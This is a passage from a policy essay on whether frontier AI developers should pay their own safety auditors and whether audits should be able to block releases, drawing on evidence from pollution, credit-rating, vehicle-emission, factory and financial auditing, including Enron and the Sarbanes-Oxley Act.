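- Level 1 corresponds to the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI.
- Level 2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a view of the whole organisation. They want the most advanced developers to reach it soon.
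- Levels 3 and 4 take progressively less on trust. At level 4 the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet, technically or organisationally.

A company that set out to deceive its auditor might therefore pass the best audit now available. This is a reason to be cautious about letting such an audit decide whether a release is allowed or blocked. It is also a reason to fund research on the higher levels, as Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, governments and AI companies to do.

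In this position, a bad report has mostly commercial consequences. Governments could refuse to buy from developers that lack a suitable audit, and set stricter requirements for health and defence. An insurer could charge a developer more or decline to cover it. These pressures can be strong for a company that sells to hospitals and ministries, but are weaker for one that sells cheap subscriptions to the public. They would hardly affect a model that the developer uses only internally, although Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover internal use too.

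The weak point is that the audited company still pays the fee. Even with rules on shares, jobs and consulting, an auditor will hope that the client comes back, and Bazerman's argument is about the effect of such hopes. Brundage and colleagues recognize this problem and call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They therefore disagree with advocates of full separation partly about timing. They would start with company fees because a profession has to exist before anyone can reform how it is paid. However, audit firms that grow up on company fees may later defend them.

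Some contributors to the proposal have a stake in it. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models, and of UL Solutions, a testing and certification company. From experience, they also have a better idea than most critics of what a developer will let an outsider see. Not every contributor endorses every recommendation.

### Outside evidence and a public decision

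On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would leave testing to specialists and the decision to the government. Amodei had long relied on what the essay calls a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company attracts the best staff and customers and its rivals copy it. He still defends that strategy but considers it insufficient. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) gives the main reason, which is that the public cannot rely entirely on large technology companies to regulate themselves because one careless developer can endanger everyone even if the rest behave well.

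Three of the five principles in the proposal concern outside scrutiny. Companies would have to assess risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would report serious incidents and share sensitive details with independent evaluators, regulators or both. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test frontier models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of human control and other areas of national security. Every frontier company would also have to give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.

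The other two principles concern speed. One aims to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without human involvement. A developer might have to wait before using a much more capable model to build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026) give the suggested wait as 60 to 90 days in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. The other principle would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

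The government could block a commercial release that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. It could also block training, or the use of a model inside the company that built it. In this respect, its power would exceed that of a drug regulator, which mainly controls what reaches patients, because a frontier model can do harm before anyone sells it. For instance, a thief could copy it, or it could help build a successor that nobody understands.

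Amodei adds that such decisions need "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic lacked that protection in June, when export controls based on no published criteria effectively took two of its models off the market. A process with stated grounds, deadlines and a right of appeal would protect developers from an official with a grudge, but it would also give them more ways to delay an order.

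The proposal is much less definite about who pays the auditors. A government licence would keep out the least competent testers, but a developer might still choose and pay one of the licensed firms, which is close to how the EU's notified bodies work. If government staff did the testing, the question of payment would mostly disappear. Stanton's account of the principles mentions both options but no rule on fees. Someone could therefore accept everything Amodei proposes about blocking power and still object to the auditors because of who pays them.

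Opponents also point to the proposer's own interests. Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that unless its revenue keeps accelerating, Anthropic cannot afford to let AI stop being an effective oligopoly. This is a reason to check the proposal's details for favours to large companies, but it does not show that the tests or the blocking power would fail. Anthropic has also voluntarily accepted some delays already. It now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research to improve later models, and it postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. However, it can drop both measures.

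Other developers support binding limits in more general terms. VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to prove their safeguards before they cross each new threshold of capability. Such a rule would put the burden of proof on the developer, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's approval gates would. Under Amodei's wording, the government would act where it finds an unacceptable risk. When the evidence is unclear, a developer that must prove safety would therefore have to wait, but under Amodei's wording it could release the model until the government objected.

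Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had already put a version of this position into a bill. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy run a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The department oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories and can run classified tests. Developers would have to take part and hand over material on request, possibly including a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned). A developer that deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

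Under that bill, a developer must take part in the testing before it can deploy a model, but the model does not have to pass. A developer that gave the department everything it asked for and received an alarming report could apparently still release the model, unless another law stopped it. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, informed by the test results. The bill, which Congress has not passed, keeps the choice of tester away from the company more clearly than Amodei's outline does.

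The prospects for such a law may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. A spokesperson for their Senate leader has promised that AI will be a top priority. Cohen expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

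### No compulsory audit and no veto

David Sacks is the best-known opponent of these plans. He co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers and was previously the administration's lead adviser on AI. In August 2026 he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him in September on fears that AI could harm people: "I think this is becoming a panic." After Amodei's November essay, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot.

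The argument behind the phrase is about fixed costs. Sacks wrote that large laboratories can absorb them, especially when they sell a single family of models, but that the approach fails for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses now use. Suppose an audit costs $3 million. One Nvidia H100 chip performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a model that takes 10^25 operations needs about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at an assumed rent of two dollars an hour. The audit would add about 20 percent to that cost. On the same assumptions, it would add about 0.2 percent to the cost of a model that takes 10^27 operations.

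In October, Sacks objected to a bill then circulating in Congress that treated models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. He said Anthropic had written it. Leading models take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the bill's threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Sacks expected the threshold to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually. But he also wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

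This concession narrows the disagreement. If the problem is that a fixed threshold comes to cover smaller firms as computing gets cheaper, legislators can set a threshold that moves. Brundage and colleagues define frontier models as those no more than about a year behind the best, which would automatically exempt older and weaker models from the duty. But a rule that covers only frontier models would leave out smaller models that anyone can download and alter, which VandeHei and Allen note have long worried safety advocates.

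*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime. A developer could release what it liked but would have to pay for harm its product caused. The people who know a model best would decide how much testing it needs, and nobody would wait for a permit. Liability works well where a court can trace the harm and the company can afford to pay. Neither condition is likely to hold after a disaster on the scale that Amodei fears, when the damage could exceed everything the developer owns. Liability and prior approval can also coexist. The EU requires certificates for some AI systems and will start to apply stricter liability rules covering software on 9 December 2026.

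Kahn (2026) also answers the charge of capture more generally in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a "DMV for AI"*, arguing that licensing need not lead to capture and that many industries thrive under safety regulation. This is correct but limited, because an industry can thrive while newcomers struggle to enter it, as Sacks predicts they will.

The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, makes a more technical case for leaving audits to the developer's judgment. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes three uses for an outsider: confirming a developer's own tests, by repeating them or checking the reasoning; trying different methods, including attacks on the safeguards; and supplying expertise the developer lacks, for instance on classified subjects. The Forum expects outside work to be most valuable when a model approaches a dangerous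 level of capability or depends on a new safeguard. A law that required the same audit for every model would use scarce experts on the easy cases.

The Forum also describes practical limits. Few organisations can do the work, and without technical standards, two assessors may test for the same danger in ways that nobody can compare. To repeat a test properly, an outsider may need a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, some of which are commercially sensitive or dangerous to share. Brundage and colleagues would reduce this last problem by letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Even so, adding inspectors increases the number of people who could leak or lose sensitive material.

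None of this shows that audits should be voluntary. According to the same report, repeating a developer's tests often turns up coding errors, hidden bias in the scoring, or results that change when a question is slightly reworded. A developer that decides when outside work is "appropriate" may skip it when an outsider would find such problems. Not all of the Forum's members share Sacks's conclusion, either. The chief executive of Anthropic, which helped found the Forum in 2023, now wants compulsory testing.

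Delay is a simpler objection. If rivals overtake a new model within six months, a 90-day review uses up half the time the model would lead the market. Users also have to wait, including people who would use the model to find and fix security flaws. Amodei would accept some delay to let safety work catch up, while Sacks sees it as a drawback with no clear benefit.

Opponents of compulsory audits can also argue that a bad audit is worse than none, because it reassures people who would otherwise be careful. Raji and colleagues supply good evidence for this, but they draw the opposite conclusion and want better audits, with independent auditors and clear standards. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to police forces, claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under a test method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not address the legal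 actions over how the company had collected its photographs of faces. Raji and colleagues draw a similar lesson from audits of companies' environmental and social records, where vague criteria let a firm buy a certificate without changing much. A sceptic who doubts that legislators will ever write clear standards may prefer having no audit requirement to creating a market in meaningless certificates.

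### Where the positions part

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth, but much of it depends on six questions that evidence or legal analysis can help answer.

1. Does payment by the audited company change what auditors find? Bazerman's theory predicts that it does, even among honest people. If findings turn out much the same whoever pays, the main reason for separation disappears and the company-pays model is the convenient choice.

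2. Can rules short of separation do enough? Brundage and colleagues rely on disclosure, cooling-off periods and an overseer for the time being. An overseer can catch an auditor who skipped a test. It will find it harder to prove that an auditor gave the client the benefit of the doubt once too often.

3. Does blocking power make products safer? A developer that fears refusal may prepare more carefully, and a veto may stop the worst releases. But a veto also makes a lenient auditor more valuable. A company that can ignore a report has little reason to put pressure on its auditor, whereas one that stands to lose a launch worth hundreds of millions of dollars has a great deal. One could consistently accept company-paid auditors for advisory reports and reject them for binding ones.

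4. Are AI tests good enough to decide a release? If a model's score changes when someone rewords a question, a result close to the limit may say little about the danger. Weak tests count against a veto that follows automatically from a score. They count less against a public authority that weighs several kinds of evidence, and they give no support to a developer that relies on the same tests to call its model safe.

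5. Who may lawfully decide? A legislature may be unable to hand a private auditor the final word over a competitor's or client's business, and courts may treat limits on releasing a model differently from limits on selling a drug. An order from a public agency has a firmer legal footing, provided that the agency follows a fair procedure.

6. Can anyone afford separation? If developers do not hire the auditors, someone else must find the money and the specialists. The numbers that legislators have had in mind are small. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill put to Congress in 2022, would have given the Federal Trade Commission 75 new positions for overseeing algorithms across the whole American economy. A levy on developers could fund far more than that, but it could not immediately produce people with the right skills, many of whom already work for the companies that need auditing.

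## Does being paid by the audited company change what auditors find?

Evidence from other industries suggests that auditors usually report fewer problems when the audited company pays them. The difference was very large among pollution auditors in India and modest among factory inspectors, and some studies of accountants found none. Few of the studies separate the effect of payment from the effects of other things that changed with it, such as who chose the auditor and whether anyone checked the work.

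### When leniency pays

An auditor who finds a problem can report it or leave it out. Let F be the future fees at stake with this client, q the chance that an adverse report loses them, S the penalty for a false report, and d the chance that someone detects it. Honesty then costs the auditor qF on average, and a false report costs dS. An auditor who cared only about money would gain by leniency when

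qF > dS

Suppose an audit firm hopes to earn another $10 million from an AI developer and sees a 50 percent chance of losing that work if its report is unfavorable. A false report would cost the firm $20 million in fines, lawsuits and lost clients if detected, but the chance of detection is only 10 percent. With these invented figures, the firm's expected loss is $5 million from an honest unfavorable report and $2 million from a false one, so leniency pays better. Honesty would pay better if, with the other figures unchanged, the chance of detection rose above 25 percent, the cost of being caught rose above $50 million, the chance of losing the work fell below 20 percent, or the expected future earnings fell below $4 million.

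| Term | In the example | Honesty pays better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| F, future fees at stake | $10 million | below $4 million |
| q, chance that a bad report loses them | 50% | below 20% |
| S, penalty for a false report | $20 million | above $50 million |
| d, chance of detection | 10% | above 25% |

Doubling the penalty would not be enough here, but an overseer who reliably caught one in three false reports would be enough. Rules on payment and appointment change the other side of the inequality. If the developer cannot choose or dismiss its auditor, q falls to nearly zero. A ban on rehiring the firm removes most of F.

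F is probably large in AI, because so few companies build frontier models that an audit firm that loses one as a client cannot easily replace it. The chance of detection varies with the claim. If an auditor approves a weak filter on a public chatbot, outsiders will probably break it within weeks, but a false statement about a model that the developer uses only internally might never be discovered.

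### Bias without calculation

Most auditors do not calculate what they would gain or lose by lying. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls the unnoticed bias described in Bazerman's earlier papers "moral seduction".

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, asked 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms to judge five invented cases in which a company's accounting pushed the limits of the rules. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those assigned to the company approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those assigned to the investor.

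Nobody was paid and nobody met a client, so a gap of eight points is notable. The auditors also had reasons to be careful, because they had recently joined from Arthur Andersen, which closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". But when they gave their own view of the right accounting figures, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

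In a second experiment, 112 people from Pittsburgh played buyers and sellers of a company, or agents advising them. After advising their side, the agents gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value and earned a bonus if it came close to the $14 million that a panel of experts had set. Sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much.

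The experimenters also varied the agents' pay, giving some a fixed fee, some a share of their side's gains, and some the prospect of further business from the person they advised. The pay scheme made no significant difference to the private estimates. Even agents on a fixed fee, who gained nothing by favouring their side, made estimates that favoured it.

If auditors behave the same way, a ban on fees that depend on the result will leave much of the bias in place, because the auditor will still work for the developer. Having a regulator appoint the auditor might do more. But the experiment had only about 19 agents in each pay group and the sums were a few dollars, so it can't show that a contract worth millions has no effect. The agents also started as advocates, whereas an auditor's job is to be neutral from the beginning.

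### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on working auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, each of its more polluting plants has had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which the plant traditionally chose and paid. Auditors visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the state's pollution board.

Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. This happened even though the rules looked fairly strict. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, each team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

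Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to try another system. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly selected about half of the plants for new rules in 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

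- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

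Towards the end of the experiment, the same colleges also back-checked a sample of plants still audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7 percent of these plants as over the legal limit for particles in the air, but the back-checks found 59 percent over it. The auditors had reported 73 percent of the plants as just under the limit, where a report attracts little attention. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

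The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80 percent. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants that did not choose or pay them. The improvement therefore did not come simply from better auditors replacing worse ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the board enforced the limits. It was lenient about small breaches, but when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, over 70 percent of the board's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities. Honest reports apparently changed behaviour mainly where the board was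 likely to shut the plant, which suggests that independence and blocking power can strengthen each other.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of payment, because the plants received all four changes together. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at a plant under the old rules also became more accurate at other such plants, even though those plants still chose and paid them. Back-checks may therefore improve audits even if the audited company still pays for them.

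Duflo and colleagues doubt that any one part of the package would have achieved much alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, they could pick a lenient one even with a central pool. An assigned auditor whom nobody checked could take the higher fee, skip the measurements and perhaps take a bribe as well. In the inequality, the package both lowered q and raised d.

An AI overseer could use back-checks like Gujarat's for some tests. If a developer keeps a frozen copy of the model, a second team can rerun a sample of the hacking problems and compare the scores. A judgment that a safeguard is "adequate" would be much harder to back-check. Much of the false reporting in Gujarat consisted of invented numbers, which back-checks are well suited to catching.

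AI evaluators also have more of a reputation to lose than Gujarat's auditors did, and few would charge less than the cost of running the tests. The size of the improvement in Gujarat is therefore a poor guide to how much a similar reform would improve AI audits. The more useful lesson is that rotation, licensing and the threat of losing the licence did little while plants chose their auditors and almost nobody repeated a measurement. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced a benefit of $7,300. A later section considers whether AI companies could pay into a similar pool.

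### Bond ratings before and after 1974

A change in who paid a credit rating agency comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. These agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. They used to charge investors for the grades, and later charged the companies that issue the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard and Poor's (S&P) in July 1974, so for four years Moody's charged issuers while S&P charged investors for ratings of the same bonds.

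*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. Once S&P also charged issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

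Because S&P's grades are compared with Moody's, a general change in the bond market cannot explain the rise. The journal version, *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), reports that S&P gave higher grades only to bonds with a greater conflict of interest, meaning those with higher expected fees or weaker credit. The higher grades might still be right if S&P had been too harsh before, but a general correction would probably have raised the grades of other bonds as well.

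Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends having issuers pay for ratings, concluding that this produces a stronger and less biased signal than charging investors or having governments sponsor ratings. It notes that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, better grades went with fewer defaults over ten years. This is some evidence that the ratings carried information. But ratings can be in the right order and still be too high, just as a teacher who adds ten marks to every exam ranks the pupils correctly but passes more of them. An AI audit that decides whether a model may be released must also judge correctly whether the model meets the required standard.

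Having someone other than the audited company pay the auditor can also shift the bias instead of removing it. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds offering higher yields. Some investors want a good rating on a risky bond because regulations then let them hold it with less capital in reserve. Similarly, a hospital that wants to use a diagnostic model but needs a certificate first might prefer a lenient auditor, even though it did not build the model.

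### Car tests and factory audits

New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions and fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Drivers choose which garage tests their vehicle. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other testing stations from 2007 to 2010 to see whether competition made testers more lenient.

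Competition between stations apparently raised pass rates, though each extra rival had a small effect. About 93 percent of cars passed. One more competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by just under 0.1 percentage points, so roughly one extra car passed for every hundred that would have failed. New stations responded more strongly to nearby rivals than established stations did.

Bennett and colleagues did not observe cheating directly, so they looked for cases where the link between competition and leniency should disappear if cheating caused it. Some stations test only the vehicles of one owner, such as a police department or a utility, and cannot lose customers to competitors. Having rivals nearby did not make these stations more lenient. The effect was also close to zero for cars from 2001 onwards, for which stricter test rules made it harder to pass a faulty vehicle by clearing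 its error codes. Both results are hard to explain if cars in areas with many stations were simply cleaner.

The test fee was small compared with the business a garage could lose. A driver whose car failed was 11 percent less likely to return for the next year's test, and a regular customer might spend $2,000 a year on repairs. For an AI audit firm, F would also include any consulting or software it hoped to sell the developer, so a cap on audit fees alone could leave most of the incentive to be lenient in place.

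The study is stronger evidence about the effect of choosing a tester than about the effect of paying one, because someone paid for every test, but customers varied in how easily they could go elsewhere. When the audited company is the buyer, more competition among audit firms may give it more chances to find a lenient one. The result for newer cars suggests that AI tests with fixed procedures and little room for discretion would be harder to skew.

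Clothing brands and other large companies hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. Usually the brand decides whether it or the factory will pay. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 such audits in 66 countries, all by one large auditing firm. On average, auditors reported 5.9 violations when the factory or its agent paid, about 8 percent fewer than the 6.5 they reported when the brand paid.

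Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory, so permanent differences between factories do not explain the gap. But nobody assigned the payer at random, and nobody knows how many violations the factories actually had. Brands that pay may also take more interest in the results, which could make auditors more thorough regardless of what they think of the factory.

Other features of the audit team mattered about as much as payment. Teams reported 4 percent fewer violations when one of their auditors had audited the factory before, which is consistent with the idea that familiarity makes auditors less independent. All-female teams reported about 6 percent more violations than all-male ones. Each extra training course taken by the team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more violations, so four or five courses corresponded to about the same difference as changing who paid.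 If AI audits are similar, a government that replaced skilled company-paid evaluators with independent but less skilled ones might find fewer problems.

### Why some studies of accountants find no effect

Most of the contrary evidence comes from financial auditing. When auditors doubt that a company can stay in business for another year, they are supposed to say so in a "going-concern" opinion. Clients dislike these warnings because they can scare off lenders and customers. If higher fees make auditors more lenient, auditors who earn more from a struggling company should be less likely to warn about it.

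DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found that auditors who earned more from consulting and other extra services were no less likely to issue a warning, and that neither audit fees nor total fees made a difference. Reynolds and Francis (2001), in *Does size matter?*, looked at how much a client mattered to the local office that audited it. They found that the largest audit firms did not favour their offices' bigger clients and, if anything, treated them more strictly.

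The usual explanation is reputation. Investors trust a company's accounts partly because they trust the auditor, so audits by a firm known for leniency are worth less to any client. Large clients also cause larger scandals and lawsuits when they fail. In the inequality, F grows with client size, but S may grow faster.

These results are a serious objection to the claim that company payment always corrupts auditors. They are weaker evidence on whether to separate auditors from the companies they audit, because clients paid every auditor in the comparison. If bias comes from working for the client at all, as the experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest, auditors with small fees may be as biased as those with large ones, and comparing them would not reveal the bias. Going-concern opinions are also a crude measure of leniency, since an auditor can be lenient about many smaller matters and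 still warn that a client may go bankrupt.

Later evidence is mixed. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that auditors of financially distressed Australian companies issued fewer going-concern warnings when they earned more from other services. The profession has long argued that such work improves auditors' judgment by teaching them more about a client, so fewer warnings might partly mean fewer false alarms. The United States restricted many of these services after Enron collapsed, and the next section covers what that achieved.

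Reputation gives an auditor a reason to be careful only if outsiders eventually learn when a report was wrong. An accountant who misses signs that a company is failing may be exposed within a year, when the company goes bankrupt. But if an AI auditor negligently approves a model that has a 2 percent chance of causing a visible disaster, 49 times out of 50 nothing will happen to reveal the negligence. Reputation should work better for common failures, such as a hiring tool that marks down older applicants, if someone collects the results.

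Duflo and colleagues accept that when a market has a few large auditors, each has more reason to protect its reputation, but they add that even very concentrated markets in the United States have not kept reporting reliably honest without a regulator. Frontier AI auditing will probably also be concentrated, at least at first, but it also has few clients.

### Telling readers about the conflict

If company payment does bias auditors, a simple remedy is to disclose the payment and let readers discount the report. Brundage and colleagues include disclosure of financial relationships among their rules for AI auditors. This works only if readers discount by about the right amount and the auditor does not respond by exaggerating.

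Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found evidence against both assumptions. In their experiment, people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate.

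Disclosure seems to have made the advice worse in two ways. Some advisers expected listeners to discount their advice, so they exaggerated to compensate. Others apparently felt free to push their own interest once listeners had been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined both mechanisms in further experiments and again found that disclosure can lead advisers to give more biased advice.

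Experimental results are not all the same. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, note that feedback, sanctions and social norms reduce the harm in some studies. But they argue that these favourable results often come from experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied advisers who had reputations to protect, and suggest that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. There, the clients were the people relying on the advice, so advisers could win business by being honest. An AI auditor hired by the developer competes for the approval of the party it is judging, as New York's garages did.

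An auditor also has less freedom to exaggerate than an adviser guessing at a jar of coins, because an audit report must cite evidence and the auditor may have to defend it to an overseer. Deliberate exaggeration may therefore be rarer in AI audits than in these experiments. But a customer who learns that the developer paid for an audit still does not know how much less to trust it. A regulator that receives dozens of reports and can repeat some of the tests has a better chance of working that out.

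## What independence rules achieved in financial auditing

Legislators can also restrict an auditor's financial ties instead of only requiring their disclosure. The United States did this for the auditors of listed companies in 2002, and the EU went further in some respects in 2014, though in both places the audited company still pays its auditor. Audits appear to have improved since, and the clearest gains came where an outside body could inspect the auditors' work.

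### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after moving at least $27 billion, almost half of its assets, off its balance sheet. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved the accounts. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting (U.S. Senate, 2002).

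Consulting fees more than doubled the income Andersen stood to lose by upsetting Enron. At a meeting in February 2001, Andersen's staff estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, Fox News (2015) reported. Andersen knew by then that Enron's chief financial officer was earning money from partnerships that traded with Enron, but it kept Enron as a client.

Andersen also reviewed its own work. It billed Enron $5.7 million for advice on some of these partnerships, then audited the accounts that included them. In 2001 it decided that a method it had recommended for one group of deals broke accounting rules, and the correction cut Enron's reported shareholder equity by $1.2 billion. That March, at Enron's request, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from overseeing the Enron work.

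Enron's board had an audit committee that was supposed to prevent this. Every year it formally reviewed whether Andersen was independent. But outside official meetings, its chairman rarely had any contact with the firm, and none of the other members Senate staff interviewed had ever contacted it about Enron. When a senator asked the chairman whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management, he replied that such auditors "would not last very long". Most directors saw Andersen's double role as an advantage.

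Andersen gave up its American licences in 2002, after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice, and rival firms bought most of its practices. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, as The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen* notes, but too late to save the firm. If a regulator shut one of the four giant firms that remained, many large companies would struggle to find an auditor without a conflict, so a threat to shut one is less believable. Frontier AI auditing could have the same problem from the start.

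### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress responded within eight months. The U.S. Congress' *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002) has five main rules on auditors.

- An audit firm may not sell an audit client eight kinds of service, including bookkeeping, valuations, the design of financial computer systems and internal auditing. It may sell others, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves in advance.
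- The audit committee, not management, hires the auditor, sets its pay and settles its disputes with managers. Committee members may not take consulting fees from the company.
- The lead partner and the reviewing partner must leave an audit after five years in a row. The firm itself may stay indefinitely.
- A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or a senior finance officer worked on that audit for the firm within the past year.
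- A new audit overseer, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects audits and punishes violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, supervises it.

In the earlier inequality, the ban on consulting lowers F, the future fees at stake. Giving the hiring decision to the audit committee should lower q, the chance that an honest report loses the client, and inspections raise d, the chance of detection. But F remains large because an audit firm can hope to keep the same client for decades.

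Under the act, companies also still pay their own auditors, and they must provide whatever amount their audit committees decide. The act makes committee members more independent of management, but they are still company directors and may prefer an auditor who causes no trouble before a share sale. Enron had an audit committee, and the new rules would have barred one of its members, John Wakeham, from taking the $72,000 Enron paid him for consulting in 2000, but rules cannot force a committee to ask hard questions.

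Congress made listed companies fund the PCAOB, which oversees auditors, through an annual levy in proportion to their market value. A company that made up 2 percent of the total value would pay 2 percent of the listed companies' share. A company cannot withhold the money if inspectors criticise its auditor. The PCAOB must spend the fines it collects on scholarships for accounting students, so it earns nothing by punishing more firms.

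### The EU's limits on tenure and fees

The European Union's 2014 regulation covers "public-interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. Its preamble identifies a potential conflict of interest in that the audited company "selects and pays the auditor". The regulation is meant to reduce this conflict while still letting companies select and pay their auditors.

The best-known difference between EU and American law is that companies in the EU must replace their whole audit firm, normally after ten years, as EUbusiness explains. National governments may shorten this period or, under certain conditions, extend it. Poland had set the limit at five years with no extension when Board Agenda's *Europe's new experiment* (2017) compared national rules.

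The regulation also bans auditors from selling their clients a long list of services and caps fees for the rest. Once an auditor has sold a client permitted extra services for three years in a row, fees for them may not exceed 70 percent of the average audit fee over those three years. If Enron had paid $25 million for its audit every year, the cap would have been $17.5 million, well below the $27 million it spent on consulting.

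A separate rule covers dependence on one client. If a client supplies more than 15 percent of an audit firm's total fees for three consecutive years, the firm must tell the client's audit committee and discuss safeguards with it. The committee must consider having another firm review the audit before the report comes out. If the share stays above 15 percent, the committee decides whether the auditor may continue, for at most two more years.

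Suppose a specialist AI audit firm earns $6 million a year from developer A, $4 million from B, $2 million from C and $8 million from smaller customers.

| Source of income | Yearly fees | Share of total | Over 15%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $6 million | 30% | Yes |
| Developer B | $4 million | 20% | Yes |
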